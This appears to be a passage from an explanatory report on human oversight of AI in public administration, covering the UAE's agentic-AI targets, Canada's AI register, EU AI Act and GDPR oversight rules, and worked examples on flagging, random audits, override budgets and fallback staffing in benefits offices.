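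Others doubt that the government can reach the target in its original form. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC says the country has the necessary computing infrastructure but will need years to redesign its policies and procedures. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, thinks 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, especially simple ones with many users. He thinks trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

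The official wording has since moved in that direction. In August, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) quoted the official Huda Al Hashimi as saying "Human leads, AI enables". WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that the strategy the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims for models "supported by Agentic AI" in half of government operations. A service in which an agent drafts a letter for an official to approve might count towards this target, but it would hardly be autonomous decision-making. The government has not said it has given up the earlier aim.

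The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can develop and exchange agents. From March 2027, an assistant called Mira should let people request government services in their own language. It will start with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that seventeen technology partners have joined FedAI. The platform could lower costs and reduce dependence on any one company, but a faulty agent could also spread quickly between ministries.

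The strategy also aims to train 80,000 employees, halve the time government operations take and improve the "quality and accuracy" of the government's work by 90%. The last target is hard to interpret. If 90% of decisions are already right, accuracy can't rise by 90%, so the government may mean that it wants to remove 90% of errors. To find out whether it has succeeded, it would have to measure how many errors officials make before the agents take over.

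### What Canada's register leaves out

In November 2025, Canada's government published a register of the AI systems it uses. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, not the public. Many summarise documents, translate or answer staff questions. One identifies employment-insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. If it is accurate, it could save officials time at little risk to claimants.

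According to the entries, a person usually makes the final decision, but there is little detail about how. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag travellers and goods as high-risk. The register doesn't explain whether an officer may ignore a flag or has to act on it. Entries rarely describe how staff learn to recognise a system's mistakes, and many don't mention that mistakes are possible. Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as a set of reliable tools instead of as part of decisions that people may want to challenge.

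Some whole systems are missing from the register. Chinook, a tool that immigration officials have used to process visa and permit applications, does not appear under that name. Only 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations have entries, although some of the others may not use AI. The register does show that Microsoft supplied 46 of the listed systems and that several departments have adopted or adapted the same chatbot, so an outsider can see where a single fault might affect many offices.

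Das and colleagues studied the register's entries, not the offices, so staff may have training and rules that the register doesn't mention. Still, a traveller stopped by the border agency cannot learn from the register whether the officer had any real choice.

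## Which arrangements of people and AI hold up

European Union law tries to guarantee that officials who work with AI have a real choice, mainly by listing what the person in charge of a system must be able to do.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who is entitled to public benefits or help judges apply the law. Its rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, obliges suppliers to design these systems so that the overseer can:

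- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system in a safe state

If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

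Monitoring for unexpected performance is the noticing step of adaptive judgement, so the Act in effect expects the overseer to notice when conditions have changed. *Article 26* of the Act also requires the office that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and so doesn't adequately address the causes of automation bias in a system's design and setting. For example, a supplier that puts a warning on the caseworker's screen still can't give her more than five minutes per file.

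These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and courts, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation also softened a duty to train staff. Offices must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

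According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems already in use on those dates fall under the rules only if someone significantly changes their design, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. A design change is an odd trigger because a system can fail without one, as the sepsis model did in 2020 when it flooded nurses with alerts after its patients changed.

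Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an office could argue that a caseworker's signature makes the decision human. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment by treating a credit score as an automated decision in itself when a lender relies heavily on it.

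Article 22 may change. Under a European Commission proposal, it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise between member states appeared to drop this idea. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament will begin only once Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

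Canada's federal government requires more human involvement in automated decisions when the stakes are higher. Under the 2021 wording of its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a system could make low-impact decisions on its own, but a person had to make the final decision if the effects were likely to be serious and hard to reverse.

### Whether the law asks for something people can do

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies of this kind, including Article 22 and the Canadian directive. He argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes a faulty or controversial system look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for its mistakes. In Nevada, for example, five-minute rulings on unemployment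 appeals would probably be much harder to defend if no referee signed them.

Green wants an agency to first justify using an algorithm for a decision and show evidence that its proposed human oversight would work. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm. Whether an algorithm is appropriate would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Under this approach, a benefit office could easily justify a program that counts the days since a notice, but it would have to prove much more before letting a system decide whether an illness had prevented someone from writing.

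Green's proposal would allow human oversight wherever an agency could show that it works. The objection that people oversee badly because offices give them bad conditions therefore does little to weaken it. The hotline staff in Allegheny County support the objection, since they had more time and information than the bail judges and did better. Green also discusses better designs, such as having people reach their own view before they see the algorithm's.

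Public approval seems a weaker safeguard than evidence. Robodebt was part of an elected government's budget, and in Flint community pressure ended the use of an effective tool. Approval also comes before use, so it has to rely on past results, which would not have prepared a hospital for the pandemic. An agency that adopted Green's procedure would be sensible to let each approval expire after a year or two, but somebody would still have to notice if conditions changed before then.

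### Who notices a change

A caseworker who reviews every case before the decision takes effect has a chance to notice the change before it harms anyone. Her chance depends partly on what she is allowed to do. Chiodo and colleagues call it "trivial monitoring" when a person can only let the system's answer through or stop it. They expect fatigue, automation bias and lack of courage to be particular risks in this role because the person is otherwise passive. They see more potential in "involved interaction", in which the system repeatedly requests input that affects what it does next. The person also learns something about what the system is doing from each request. But it becomes harder to say afterwards who was responsible for the result.

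This classification is mathematical rather than experimental, and a person can answer many questions and still have little control over the result. Australia's aged-care assessors answer many questions that affect an older person's funding, but they can't change a result they know to be wrong. Chiodo and colleagues cite earlier work that lists four conditions for effective oversight: the person must understand the system, have the self-control to act on her own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. The assessors lack the power to intervene, while the caseworker who accepts every recommendation in seconds has that power but has lost the habit of using it.

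Chiodo and colleagues also point out that correcting an answer takes more skill than recognising that something is wrong with it. A reviewer who must replace the system's decision has to be as good at the task as the system. An office could therefore make better use of an ordinary reviewer by letting her send a suspicious case to a specialist without having to supply the right answer.

If people decide first and the AI checks their work, either of them may notice the change. The caseworker reads the file before seeing any recommendation, and the office gets a record of how often she and the AI disagree. If they have disagreed in 5% of cases for years and now disagree in 15%, something has probably changed, even if nobody yet knows which of them is wrong. If both are out of date in the same way, the rate won't change. This arrangement also saves little of the caseworker's time, so it suits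 serious decisions better than routine ones.

An AI system can save some of that time by pointing to the facts that matter without recommending a decision. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, simulated this with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. A simulated reader could see up to ten facts about each home. When an algorithm chose the facts separately for each home, favouring surprising ones, the reader's losses from wrong estimates were less than half as large as when it showed the same facts for every home. The ten chosen facts also led to better estimates than all 43 did.

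In a benefit office, such an algorithm might highlight the dates of the hospital stay. Guo and Spiess add that a highlighted fact comes straight from the file, whereas a language model's summary may contain something false. However, their simulated reader knew how the features of homes usually go together, and a change in conditions could make that knowledge wrong. Real caseworkers might also assume that anything the system had not highlighted was unimportant.

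When people review cases only on appeal, they rely on claimants to notice mistakes. Claimants know about a hospital stay or a postal strike even if the file doesn't mention it, and when wrongful refusals rise, appeals tend to rise too. But appeals reveal mistakes only after the harm is done, and they don't reveal benefits granted by mistake or wrongful refusals of people too ill to appeal. Someone also has to look for patterns in the appeals and act on them, which the department behind Robodebt did not do.

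People can also set the AI system's policy, let it make every individual decision, and thoroughly audit a random sample of those decisions. The auditors are best placed to notice a widespread change, because they see results from every office, but they may easily miss a change that affects few people. If ten of 10,000 claimants have a rare disease, a random sample of 500 will probably contain none of them.

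### Why flags fail when they are most needed

Many offices would prefer that staff review only the cases the system flags as doubtful. This may be the best use of their time when conditions are stable.

In a hypothetical office, an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 2% of them wrong. Staff have time to review 500 decisions, and they catch 60% of the errors in the cases they review. If they review 500 cases flagged for review, and those contain half of the 200 errors, they catch 60. If they reviewed 500 random cases instead, those would contain about 10 errors, and staff would catch about 6.

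Then conditions change. The error rate rises to 8%, and the flags become no better than chance:

| | Normal month | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 decisions | 200 | 800 |
| Errors among the 500 flagged cases | 100 | 40 |
| Errors that staff catch | 60 | 24 |
| Errors that get through | 140 | 776 |

A manager who judged the system by how many errors reviewers found would think it had improved, because that number fell from 60 to 24.

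Flags can fail in this way because they usually depend on the same data and assumptions as the decisions. A system might flag a late appeal if its estimate is borderline or the file looks unusual. During a postal strike, a late appeal may look ordinary, so the system refuses it without flagging it.

The office can detect the change by using some of its reviews on random cases. Suppose it reviews 400 flagged cases and 100 random ones. If the errors are spread evenly among the flagged cases, staff will catch about 49 errors in a normal month, compared with 60 if they review only flagged cases. After the change, they will catch 24 with either method, but the average number of errors they catch in the 100 random cases will rise from 1.2 to 4.8. If the office investigates whenever this number reaches four in a month, it will investigate in about seven out of ten months after the change, and in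 only about one normal month in thirty.

Getting this warning means that about 11 more errors go uncaught each month. If the warning lets the office return to the old error rate one month sooner, it prevents 600 errors, as many as the random reviews add in about four and a half years.

The calculation assumes that staff are as good at spotting errors as before. If the change also misled them, and they caught only 15% of the errors they saw, the random reviews would still turn up 1.2 errors a month, so nobody would be warned. Staff therefore need to check the random cases more thoroughly than the flagged ones, for example by calling the claimant and requesting missing records.

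### When overrides are scarce

A caseworker who notices a bad decision may still be unable to change it, because an override can use up a scarce bed or a supervisor's time. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) analyses this problem in homelessness services. In its model, the default policy gives a transitional housing place to the household in greatest need. The caseworker can instead give it to a household that would benefit more, but she has a limited number of overrides.

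She should use an override if the gain is at least as large as what the override would be worth to her later:

threshold = V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

Here τ is the number of decisions left, including the present one, and k is the number of overrides left. V is the total welfare she can expect from the remaining decisions and overrides, so the formula compares keeping all k overrides with using one now. Suppose she has two decisions and one override left. An override achieves nothing half of the time, and otherwise gains a household an average of 20 more nights of stable housing. Saving the override is then worth 10 nights on average, so she should use it now only if it gains at least 10.

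When she has more decisions ahead, the best strategy depends on how much the gains from overriding vary. If most are modest but a few are enormous, as when a household is in immediate danger, she should save her overrides for those few. If the gains are all similar, she should use her overrides early and routinely. Pokharel and colleagues prove that how often she should override depends only on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their size.

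An office that counts overrides to detect problems can therefore miss them. If a change made every bad decision three times as harmful but no more common, a perfectly rational caseworker who understood the change would override as often as before. A low override rate also doesn't prove that she has stopped paying attention, since she may be saving her overrides for an emergency.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. They used decision trees to reconstruct the usual rule for assigning households, and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards types of housing where people had recently left and freed places. They also overrode the rule more often on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers treat these patterns as descriptive, because staffing and intake schedules could also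 produce them.

Still, the St. Louis records suggest that an office should compare its override rate with the rate at the same time of year and with a similar number of free places. Otherwise it could take a rise in overrides as a sign of a faulty algorithm when the cause was a few empty beds. If staff do use up a limited budget of overrides early, they will have few left for a crisis late in the year. The model doesn't show how many to hold back for a crisis, because it assumes that the distribution of gains stays the same. But an office can at least let caseworkers record that they disagree with a decision, even when no bed is available to change it.

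### Time, practice and a way to stop

An office could ask for a one-line reason whenever someone accepts or refuses a recommendation, so that refusing is as quick as accepting. It could also investigate both agreements and disagreements with the recommendations, unlike Nevada's plan.

Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect a system's failures after long use, and whether they can override it in practice. An office could slip 50 wrong recommendations into the normal queue, with a safeguard so that none takes effect. If staff caught 30, the office would have measured the 60% detection rate assumed in the flagging example. The planted errors would probably resemble errors the office had seen before, so a good result would show that staff were alert, but not that they would recognise a new kind of problem.

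Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations of the system's output reduce over-reliance only in some conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a good reason to check. A link to the page of the file that shows the hospital dates might therefore be more useful than three paragraphs of reasoning about the deadline.

Rotating staff between AI-assisted and unaided work might keep their skills fresh, but the evidence is indirect. It comes mostly from research on how skills fade, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear loss after a limited period with AI. Rotation would be useful even if skills didn't fade, because the office could assign cases to the unaided group at random and get a continuous supply of decisions that the system had not influenced. If the two groups' decisions differed more over time, that would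 be a warning, as a growing number of disagreements would be if people decided first.

An office also needs a way to work without the system. The AI Act requires a stop in a "safe state", which is easy to understand for a factory machine, but if a benefits system simply stops, people can't pay their rent. The hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts could do so because nurses were still watching the patients. A benefits office would have to decide in advance what continues during a stoppage. For example, it could keep making payments already approved and hold back all new refusals.

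The office would also need enough staff to work without the system. If each of the 10,000 monthly decisions takes a caseworker half an hour, that is 5,000 hours of work a month, or about 31 full-time staff. An office that has kept eight can handle roughly a quarter of the cases, so it has to know which ones to handle first. Working without the system for one day every few months would show whether staff can still find the files, apply the current rules and reach the people whose cases can't wait.
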